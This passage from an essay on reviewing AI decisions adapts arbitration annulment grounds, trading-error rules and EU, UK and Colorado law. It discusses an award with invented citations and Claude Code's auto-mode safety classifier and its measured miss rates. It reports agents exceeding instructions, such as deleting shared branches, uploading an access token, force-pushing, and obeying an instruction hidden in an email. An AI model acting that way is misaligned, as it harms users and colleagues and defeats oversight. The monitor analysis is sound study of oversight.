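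A check on AI decisions should go deeper than the Court required by letting the checker reopen any fact on which a ground depends. Courts reviewing an award may leave the facts as the tribunal found them, which makes sense if both sides have had a chance to present evidence. But many AI errors are errors of fact, such as matching a claimant to somebody else's wages, and those facts may not have been tested before.

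Deep review also needs a record of the reasoning behind a decision. EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* reads the ruling as requiring awards to explain how the arbitrators interpreted EU law. If an AI system records only a reason code, even a careful reviewer will have little to examine.

### Two replies to the objection

One reply is that a narrow check can supplement an appeal rather than replace it. The claimant then gives up nothing, so the check does not need the claimant's consent. It may also help people who would never have appealed, who are the majority in the health and moderation data.

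This reply holds only if the check leaves the appeal intact. An agency might cut its appeals staff because "every decision has already been checked", or an appeals officer might take a passed check as a sign that the decision was right. A similar issue arose in RFC Seraing. Belgian law made the CAS award binding between the parties and gave it value as evidence in disputes with others. The Court ruled out both effects until a court able to refer questions of EU law to it had reviewed the award for consistency with EU public policy. By the same reasoning, a pass on a narrow check should not count against a claimant on appeal, and the time the check takes should not count toward the claimant's deadline.

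The other reply is that fully reviewing every decision may cost too much. That depends on the number of decisions, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and spends 30 minutes reviewing a denial of medical treatment and two minutes reviewing a moderation decision.

| Decisions to review | Number per year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
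| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | about 1,300 |
| Restrictions by eight social media platforms, at the rate for late 2025 | 1.26 billion | about 26,000 |
| All restrictions in the EU database, at the September 2026 rate | 7.7 billion | about 160,000 |

Reviewing every Medicare Advantage denial looks feasible for an industry of this size, even if each case takes twice as long as assumed, but reviewing every moderation decision by hand looks much less realistic. An institution that relies on the cost argument should therefore publish its own calculation. Even if the argument holds for the whole caseload, it may not hold for the most serious decisions, such as permanent account bans, because they are a small part of the total.

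A critic could respond that an organisation that cannot afford to review its decisions should make fewer of them. This objection has some merit where an agency automated its work to save money and left claimants to suffer the consequences of its errors. It is weaker where making fewer decisions would mean slower help for everyone, or harmful posts staying online.

### What the law already requires

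The law may settle whether a narrow check is enough before a designer weighs these arguments. The table covers the main general rules in the EU and the UK, and one US state law.

| Law | What the affected person can demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest certain fully automated decisions | In force |
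| DSA, Article 17 | Specific reasons for a restriction, including any use of automation | In force |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free complaint within at least six months, which the platform may not decide solely by automated means | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No individual right, but staff must be able to override a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Appears to apply since 2 August 2026 |
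| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An explanation, correction of wrong data and, within limits, human review | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

**GDPR.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The three rights in the table apply to decisions under a contract or by consent. If legislation authorises the decision, as it often will for a benefits agency, that legislation must provide suitable safeguards, so the agency has to check national law as well.

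The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In summer 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the wider GDPR amendments as still under negotiation.

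Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires more than a narrow check. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the content was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms. The platform therefore has to consider whether its decision was right, and would not comply if it looked only for listed defects. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled. A platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, but it may still remove the original post automatically. Small platforms are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from the duty to give reasons.

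**AI Act.** Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the EU's AI law as amended in July 2026. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. The amendment postponed this duty to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes granting and revoking public benefits but does not list content moderation. Its entry on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims.

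Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a different decision. It is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A deployer could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. An agency would be unwise to rely on that argument, since it will need to produce such explanations by the end of 2027.

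The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so having an official click "approve" may not be enough to exempt a decision. Ministers can further define the phrase by regulation.

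Under the Act's rules for law enforcement, a police force may withhold the normal safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In effect, this unusual provision requires the force to review its decision without waiting for a challenge from the person affected, who may not know there was a decision to contest.

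Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new statute covers consequential decisions that automated tools "materially influence", and it takes effect on 1 January unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers decisions about insurance and public benefits, among others. People must receive a plain-language description of an adverse decision within 30 days, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Human review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so the statute itself allows the argument that review costs too much. California's privacy regulations let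 consumers opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Apart from the British police provision, the rights to human review in these laws generally depend on a request from the person affected. They do little for people who never complain, and a narrow check on every decision could fill part of that gap. The laws also offer little protection against a software agent that deletes a user's files, because this will often fall outside their definitions of a significant or high-risk decision, so the designer may have to set the minimum requirements in such cases.

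### A decision rule

Where the law leaves a choice, the designer can compare the extra cost of full review with the harm it would prevent. As before, *b* is the share of decisions that are bad. Let *h* be the average harm when a bad decision survives, *m*ₙ and *m*ᶠ the miss rates of narrow and full review, and *c*ₙ and *c*ᶠ their costs per decision. Leaving false alarms aside, full review is worth its extra cost if

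*b*(*m*ₙ − *m*ᶠ)*h* > *c*ᶠ − *c*ₙ

Both miss rates must include all wrong decisions, even those with none of the listed defects. Suppose that 13% of medical denials are wrong, as in the 2019 audit sample, and that narrow review misses 60% of them and costs $4 per case, while full review misses 10% and costs $40. Full review then pays for itself if a surviving error does more than about $550 of harm. The harm from many refused scans and nursing stays would exceed that, though the harm from a refused walker might not. The calculation has to use harm to the patient, since an insurer that counted only its own losses would get a much lower figure.

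The formula treats all harm as a matter of money and averages it across people, so it should not decide the most serious cases. The following procedure puts consent, severity and reversibility first:

1. Provide an appeal wherever the law gives people a right to contest whether a decision was right. A narrow check can then only be an addition.
2. Ask whether the person freely accepted limited review. They must have known what they were giving up and have been able to refuse without losing something they need. If so, and if the decision affects nobody else, a narrow check can be the only review.
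3. Without such consent, give a full review to any decision that could cause severe or irreversible harm, whether or not anybody complains. The review should come before the decision takes effect, unless waiting would be dangerous.
4. For less serious decisions that the organisation can reverse, run a narrow check on all of them and keep a working appeal. An appeal works if people receive usable reasons, the reviewer can change the outcome in time to matter, and random samples of unappealed decisions contain few errors.
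5. If the volume is too high for the reviews in step 3, or no working appeal exists for step 4, reduce the number of decisions the system may make alone.

The table applies the procedure to five cases.

| Decision | Free consent | Harm if wrong | Volume | Working appeal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency stops a disability payment | No | Severe, and back pay may come too late to prevent an eviction | Moderate | Doubtful if claimants miss the deadline | Full, before the payment stops |
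| Platform permanently bans a personal account | In form only | Serious, but reversible if the platform keeps the data | Moderate | Doubtful | Full, soon after a temporary suspension |
| Marketplace removes one of a trader's thousands of listings | In form only | Usually minor and reversible | Very high | Yes, if the trader can use it easily | Narrow, plus appeal |
| Agent clears its user's own temporary files | Yes | Minor, because programs can recreate the files | High | Not needed | Narrow only |
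| Agent deletes the only copy of shared records | Not from everyone affected | Severe and irreversible | Low | None could restore the records | Full, before deletion |

The account ban is the hardest of these cases. If the platform waits for a reviewer, a dangerous account may stay active, but if it acts at once, an innocent user may lose access. A temporary suspension limits both risks, provided someone reviews it within days. The number of permanent bans a platform issues determines whether it can review them that quickly, so it should count them separately from removals of single posts, which are far more common.

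## Writing the grounds for setting a decision aside

A narrow check catches only the defects on its list, so the list should start from the errors that do the most harm. A designer who copies the ICSID grounds may build a check for problems the organisation rarely has.

### Ranking the errors

The harm an error leaves behind depends on how badly it hurts each person, how many people it affects, how likely someone is to notice it and how much of the damage a repair can undo. Let *N* be the number of people affected per 100,000 decisions and *s* the harm to each. Let *p* be the chance that somebody recognises the error and reports it in time, and *q* the share of the harm that a repair would then undo. The remaining harm is

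*N* × *s* × (1 − *pq*)

The formula multiplies *p* by *q* because a repair helps people only if the errors in their cases are discovered. A wrongly stopped payment can therefore do lasting harm even though the agency can always pay the arrears. If only one in ten affected claimants complains, at least 90% of the harm remains.

The table applies the formula to six errors, using invented figures. Harm ranges from 1, for a trader who loses one listing among thousands, to 100, for a tenant who loses a home.

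| Error | *N* | *s* | *p* | *q* | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's system refuses nursing care after misjudging how soon the patient will recover | 400 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14,400 |
| Platform bans an account without identifying the post at fault | 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3,360 |
| Agent told to clear temporary files also deletes the user's drafts | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 800 |
| Platform bans a journalist for a threat the journalist was only quoting | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 540 |
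| Agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email and deletes shared records | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 380 |
| Agency's system enters a payment stop against the wrong claimant | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 360 |

Real values of *N* and *p* should come from random samples, since complaints data would miss most errors with a low *p*. The harm scores are judgements, so the designer should check whether doubling a doubtful score changes the order.

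A ranking by total harm can also obscure rare but severe harm. The payment stop comes last in the table because claimants usually notice it, but a claimant who doesn't get the money back in time could be evicted. Any error that could do severe and irreversible harm to even one person should therefore stay under consideration, however low its total harm.

The designer turns the ranking into grounds by asking what trace each error leaves in the record. Errors with the same trace can share a ground. For example, if software deletes a user's drafts without authority, or ends a payment it was only authorized to suspend, a checker can find the error by comparing the action with the authority for it. Errors that leave no trace need an appeal or a full review. If a program can block an error in advance, for instance by refusing to delete anything outside a named folder, that is better than writing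 a ground for it.

The list of grounds should be short because every ground adds false alarms. If each ground wrongly stops 1% of sound decisions, independently of the others, five grounds together stop about 5% of them and fifteen stop about 14%.

### Questions the record can answer

The next table turns the arbitration grounds into questions that a checker can answer without deciding the case again.

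| Arbitration ground | Ground for AI decisions | Question for the checker | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest excess of powers | Excess of mandate | Did a law, published rule or user instruction authorise this action against this target? | The rule or instruction in force at the time, and the action taken |
| Conflict with public policy | Intolerable outcome | Is the result on the published list of outcomes that may never stand? | The result and its effect on the person |
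| Serious departure from a rule of procedure | No notice or hearing | Did the person receive notice of the case against them, and did anyone consider their reply? | Proof of delivery, the reply and what happened to it |
| Failure to state reasons | No reasons, or reasons that do not fit | Would the stated facts and rule, if correct, lead to this decision, and do they appear in the file and the rulebook? | The reasons, the input data and the text of the rule |
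| Improper constitution or corruption of the tribunal | Compromised decision-maker | Did the approved model version make the decision, from inputs that nobody had tampered with? | Model version, settings and a log of inputs |

The first two grounds need their own detailed tests, because people can reasonably disagree about what an instruction authorised or which outcomes are intolerable.

The reasons ground has to allow for the fact that a language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how the system reached its decision. A checker usually can't detect this, but can see whether the file contains the facts in the explanation. If a letter lists a claimant's March earnings as $2,400 and the file has no wage record for that month, the reasons do not fit the file.

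The last row merges two ICSID grounds, since software cannot take a bribe but outsiders can manipulate it. Suppose a platform tests and approves version 7 of its moderation model, but one server still runs version 5. Every decision from that server has the same defect, so the platform can set them all aside together without waiting for complaints.

A biased model that the organisation has approved would pass this check. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026), the arbitrator Sophie Nappert doubts that a human or algorithmic arbitrator's lack of impartiality is in itself a ground for resisting enforcement under the New York Convention. Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute resolution platform Kleros, adds that the usual remedy of disclosing an arbitrator's relationships works poorly for software, because its bias is structural. The record of one decision will seldom show that a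 model treats a group worse than others, so finding such bias requires auditing many decisions.

If one of the questions can't be answered from the record, the decision should fail the check. Otherwise the organisation, which keeps the logs, would benefit from keeping them badly.

### Slips and new facts

An agency can borrow two of the ICSID Convention's simpler remedies. One, the power to correct clerical errors, often called a slip rule, suits mistakes such as a payment stop entered against the wrong person. Both the error and the decision the system should have entered must be apparent from the record. If the wage match names claimant 4172 but the stop was entered against claimant 4127, the agency can restore the payment at once. It should not transfer the stop to claimant 4172 until that person has had notice and a chance to reply.

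Some cases of mistaken identity are not slips. If the system attributed the wages to claimant 4127 because two people share a name, the record may be consistent but wrong. A different date of birth on the wage record would reveal the mistake, but without such a conflict the claimant has to show that the wages belong to someone else.

A letter from the employer could prove this, and the agency would then need the power to revise its decision. Article 51 of the ICSID Convention allows revision only if neither the tribunal nor the applicant knew of the decisive fact at the time of the award, and the applicant's ignorance was not due to negligence. The negligence condition is reasonable for states and companies with lawyers, but too harsh for a claimant who did not realise that an old payslip mattered. An agency could ask only whether the fact is new to the file and would probably have changed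 the decision.

### Sorting the six errors

| Error | Remedy | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing care refused after a misjudged recovery | None | The correct criteria, a proper notice and reasons that would justify refusal if the forecast were right |
| Account banned without identifying the post | Annulment: no reasons | A notice that names a policy but no post |
| Agent deletes the user's drafts | Annulment: excess of mandate | An instruction that covers temporary files only |
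| Journalist banned for quoting a threat | None | A real post, a rule against threats and a penalty that the rule allows |
| Agent obeys a hidden instruction | Annulment: compromised decision-maker | A log that traces the deletion to the text of an email, not to the user |
| Payment stop against the wrong claimant | Slip rule | Two claimant numbers that do not match |

In the two serious cases without a remedy, the system followed its procedure but misjudged the facts. A checker could discover this only by assessing the patient's condition or reading the journalist's post in context, which is what an appeal does. The intolerable outcome ground might cover the nursing refusal if the refusal put the patient in immediate danger, but not if it only slowed recovery. Both decisions are serious enough to deserve a full review anyway.

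For the two deletions, the check has to come before the agent acts.

### Clearly erroneous trades

Software often makes stock trades in a fraction of a second, and US exchanges have long been able to cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". An exchange judges this mainly by how far the price was from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the trade. It does not consider whether buying the stock was sensible.

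Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* gives the thresholds below. The same thresholds apply to off-exchange trades under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers.

| Reference price or event | Market hours, for stocks without price bands | Before and after market hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
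| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Event involving 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Event involving 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |
| Leveraged exchange-traded funds and notes | Not applicable | Market-hours threshold multiplied by the leverage |

Suppose a stock last sold for $40, and at 5:10 p.m., after the market has closed, a program buys 1,000 shares at $46. That price is 15% above the last sale, and the threshold is 10%, or $44. The program's owner has until 5:40 p.m. to file a complaint. Nasdaq generally rules within 30 minutes of receiving a complaint, and no later than the market's opening on the next trading day. If it finds the trade clearly erroneous, it voids the trade. If the program had paid $43.90, the trade would normally stand, even though an obvious software fault had made the owner overpay by $3,900.

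Until 6:10 p.m., an owner who missed the deadline could still ask Nasdaq to consider the complaint, but only if the price was extreme. In this example, that means above $52, which is three times the threshold, or above the stock's highest price of the past year. A senior Nasdaq official can also review the trade without a complaint, generally within 30 minutes of detecting the error.

The party that loses from such a ruling can sometimes appeal, but only for a short time. The exchange operator MIAX allows 30 minutes from the ruling, according to its *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023). FINRA allows no appeal against rulings that it makes jointly with other market regulators. According to its rule, "immediate finality" may be necessary to keep the market orderly when an event affects 20 or more securities.

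The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, did much to shape the present rules. Exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, but only those at least 60% away from the reference price, so a trader who sold at half the usual price had no remedy. The exchanges then adopted rules that gave officials less discretion to depart from fixed standards. Officials can still consider factors such as news or a system malfunction in smaller cases, but not in events involving five or more securities.

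Price bands have since replaced much of this review. During market hours, they stop most stocks from trading too far from recent prices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) sets out Nasdaq's decision to let trades within the bands stand, with a few listed exceptions, such as when the reference price was wrong.

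Major exchanges plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, and LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) proposes price bands for those hours too. The lower limit would be 20% below the closing price or the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit would be 20% above whichever is higher. If a stock closed at $40 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. was at $42, overnight trades could take place only between $32 and $50.40.

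AI decisions often have no equivalent of a market price, but some have a usable reference. An agency could flag any payment that falls by more than half in a month, and a software company could stop an agent that tries to delete ten times as many files as in any earlier run. Such thresholds make it possible to calculate whether an error is "manifest", but they only catch errors of size. An exchange won't undo a trade because a program bought the wrong company's shares at the market price, and a threshold wouldn't help a claimant whose payment stopped because of somebody else's modest wages.

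The 30-minute deadline suits traders, who watch their positions constantly, and it protects the other party to a trade, who may already have resold the shares. Benefit claimants don't monitor their cases that closely, and an agency that has stopped a payment seldom relies on its decision the way a buyer who resells shares relies on a trade. Designers should therefore copy the fixed thresholds and the own-motion power, but not the short deadline.

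### Annulment meets AI

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home operator and its trade association asked the Quebec Superior Court to set aside an arbitration award that they believed AI had drafted. The operator had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it had not been paid. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late because the contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, and the notice came nearly three years after the authority's final refusal.

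The operator and the association argued first that the award conflicted with public policy, because Quebec law does not let a contract change the statutory time limit for suing. The court rejected this argument and held that even an error about a public policy rule would not be a ground for annulment unless the result itself was irreconcilable with fundamental principles.

They succeeded on the ground that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. He had relied on one article, three court judgments and one arbitral award, none of which existed. The references for the judgments led to unrelated cases. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use and that using AI was not a listed ground. The court agreed on the second point but found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated his authority. The parties had chosen him to decide, and the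 invented sources were central to his reasoning. On 22 April 2026, the court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The court inferred the use of AI from false citations, and stressed that minor use of AI or a few wrong references might not justify annulment.

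The arbitrator's conclusion may still have been correct. Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, although another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the issue raised in ARIHQ. The Quebec Superior Court noted that a decision without errors might survive an appeal despite a procedural breach. Annulment can therefore remove a decision that would have survived an appeal.

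The court also offered a useful test of seriousness, which was whether a party could reasonably believe that a proper check of the sources would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The party did not have to prove that the result would have been different. A check on AI decisions could apply the same test to a missing notice, since proving that a reply would have changed the result means deciding the case again.

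The delegation argument applies to other decisions only where somebody promised that a human would decide. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Ast argues that the important question is whether the process matched that promise. If a benefits agency's rules require an officer to decide and the officer approves every recommendation unread, the agency has the same delegation problem as the arbitrator. If the rules authorise software to decide, using AI is not a defect in itself, but a letter that cites a non-existent regulation still fails to give valid reasons for the decision.

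*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, proposes letting AI alone decide some disputes, but only in pilot schemes for highly structured disputes that are numerous and low in value, and only if both parties agree. Nobody could alter the system's configuration during a case. A human would check the award for legality and due process, which is very close to a narrow check on an AI decision.

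The proposal also calls for a file listing the tools and versions used, with sealed logs and digital fingerprints that expose later changes. Courts could then apply the existing grounds without reopening the merits. But the fingerprints prove only that nobody altered the recorded steps, not that the log is complete or the award correct. A hidden instruction could still mislead the system, and the log would accurately record the result.

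Existing practice is more cautious. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*. Both parties must opt in, and a trained human reviews every draft award, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains. Even so, Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns that a losing party might claim the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI. Consent reduces that risk, but Nappert argues that although parties can waive the New York Convention's procedural objections, they cannot waive its public policy ground.

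### Ordinary mistakes and stretched grounds

Listed grounds leave many ordinary mistakes uncorrected. A ground or the slip rule would catch four of the six errors, but repairing all four would remove only about a quarter of the remaining harm. Almost all the rest comes from refused nursing care.

The designer can reduce this gap by finding a sign that often accompanies the mistake. Suppose sampling shows that half of the wrong nursing refusals ignored an assessment by the patient's own doctor. The insurer could add a ground for setting aside any refusal that does not address such an assessment when it is in the file. If the check came before the refusal took effect, the uncaught share of the harm would fall from 75% to 39%. The checker would decide only whether the reasons address the doctor's view, not whether they are convincing. Some sound refusals would also fail, but the insurer could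 reissue them with better reasons. The journalist's case has no equally simple sign, so mistakes like it will still need an appeal.

The opposite danger is that reviewers who see an unfair result will stretch a ground until it covers the case. Quebec's Court of Appeal, for example, once held that arbitrators must apply public policy rules correctly, as a court would. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that requirement in 2003 because it would inevitably lead courts to examine the merits.

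A gap in the list of grounds encourages courts to stretch the others. Quebec's list has no ground for defective reasons, so the court in ARIHQ had to treat invented citations as evidence of delegation, and delegation as a breach of procedure. The court's argument is persuasive, but a ground covering reasons based on non-existent sources would have led to the same result more directly and left later courts less room to extend the reasoning.

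An organisation can test whether its reviewers are stretching the grounds by giving the same files to two reviewers separately. If they often disagree about a ground, its wording is probably too vague. For the notice ground, the organisation can also hide the evidence on the merits, such as the claimant's wages, so that a reviewer can't annul a decision because the sum looks wrong.

Reviewers also need a way to handle a decision that looks wrong but has none of the listed defects. If they can only annul it or let it stand, a conscientious reviewer will be tempted to find a defect that isn't there. The organisation should let reviewers refer such cases to an appeals officer, without requiring the affected person to file anything, and should count these referrals separately from annulments. If the same mistake keeps appearing in referrals, the designer can check whether it leaves a trace that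 would support a new ground.

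## Testing whether a decision exceeded its mandate

The test below breaks the question "was this authorised?" into steps, so that two people working separately should reach the same answer. A checker who asks only the overall question will often judge by how they feel about the result.

1. Write the mandate down in checkable form. List the actions it permits, the people or things they may affect, any limit on amount or time, and anything that has to happen first. Take each item from the user's words, the published rule or the statute, and record which.
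2. State what the decision does in the world. Describe its effect, such as "this person gets no money from Friday", and ignore the name the software gives it.
3. Compare the two, item by item.
4. Treat silence as no authority. If the mandate does not cover the action, the target or the amount, the decision fails, even if it looks sensible.

Suppose a regulation lets an agency recover overpaid benefits by deducting up to 15% of each payment, after at least 28 days' notice. The software gives 30 days' notice and then deducts 25%. The action and the timing are within the mandate, but the amount exceeds it, so the checker can set the deduction aside.

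The fourth step would stop most useful work if it were applied to every action. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't mention opening files, but the agent can't fix the bug without opening some. The mandate therefore needs a standing list of harmless supporting steps, and an action that the instructions don't mention should count against the decision-maker only if it isn't on that list.

In arbitration, doubt about whether a tribunal exceeded its powers favors the award, which survives unless the excess is manifest. That makes sense after a full hearing, when annulment would waste years of work. But an agent that is unsure whether its mandate covers a deletion can simply ask the user first.

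### A permission check for a coding agent

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, is probably the fullest published example of a mandate test on live decisions. Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks the user before each edit or command. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention to them. Some turn the requests off altogether. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle option, in which a classifier (here, a second AI model) checks risky actions before they run.

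Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work in a code project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both were trying to finish the task and had no hostile aim, which makes this kind of overreach hard to tell from ordinary problem-solving.

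Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically pre-approved | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None, because the user can review the edits in version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | The classifier |

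The first two tiers work as the standing list of harmless steps. Many users had given Claude Code blanket permission to run any script. Read literally, that permission would authorise almost anything, but users granted it for convenience while they still had the safeguard of approving other actions by hand. Auto mode drops blanket permissions and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

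For an action in tier 3, the classifier checks block rules, then exceptions, then the user's intent. Anthropic supplies more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, relying on unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. One of the few exceptions lets the agent install software packages that the project's files already list. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, but users can add their own servers, rules and exceptions.

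The classifier's rule on intent is very close to the fourth step of the test. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and it does not count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. The classifier also evaluates effects rather than wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script will do.

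The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the verdict, for example by falsely claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

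Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier was also given the explanations and the files, it did worse on cases of overreach. When it was given only the actions, it had the lowest miss rate of any combination, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for because it could not compare the actions with the mandate.

Delegation needs its own check because one agent's instruction looks like a user's request to the agent that receives it. The classifier therefore examines the task at the handover, when it can still check whether the user wanted the task done. A benefits agency that uses contractors has the same problem, so its checker should trace authority back to the statute rather than to the contract.

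### Two vague instructions

The comparison becomes difficult in two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In the other, a user told it to "cancel my job", meaning a long-running task on a shared cluster.

| Step | "Clean up old branches" | "Cancel my job" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Remove some branches, with no indication of which are old or whether shared ones count | Cancel one job belonging to the user |
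| Effect | Deletes every branch on the shared server that matches a pattern the agent wrote | Deletes the job with the most similar name |
| Comparison | The instruction arguably covers deletion, but not these targets | The instruction covers cancellation, but the target is a guess |
| Result | Block | Block |
| Wording that would probably pass | "Delete the branches on the server that we merged before June" | "Cancel job 4821" |

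In the branches case, the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The deletion could also be irreversible, and colleagues may have been using the branches. An agent that listed the branches and asked which to delete would have stayed within any reasonable reading of the instruction.

The word "my" makes the other case easier, because a program can test whether a job belongs to the user. The cluster presumably records who started each job, so a simple lookup could stop the agent from cancelling a colleague's. The lookup would not show which job the user meant if they had two running. Auto mode's classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's search, so if the user never named the job, it can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for protection against hidden instructions.

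### How often the classifier was wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives each action a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
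| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter flagged 850, and the second look cleared about 810 of them. But the second look also cleared several cases of overreach that the filter had caught, raising the number missed from about three to about nine of the 52.

With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases, so its 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new ones. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and results may differ with later models.

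A false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still mean that most blocks are mistaken. Suppose one action in 1,000 exceeds the user's instructions. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would stop about eight of the ten that do and about 40 that don't, so five blocks in six would be wrong. This is tolerable for a coding agent, because the system tells the agent why it blocked the action and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and consults the user. In a benefits agency, a mistaken block would cost the agency a little money if it held up a deduction, but could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent if it held up a payment.

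In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change. The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

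These are failures of the third step. The classifier found something that looked like approval and did not check how far it extended. A designer could require the checker to quote the words that authorise the action and, separately, the words that identify the target, and to reject the decision if either is missing. The checker would then reject a decision to overwrite history based on "Clean up the PR", because that request doesn't mention overwriting history. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, and it would surely raise more false alarms. Anthropic tried changing its instructions to the classifier and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

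Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

### Mandates that the user signs

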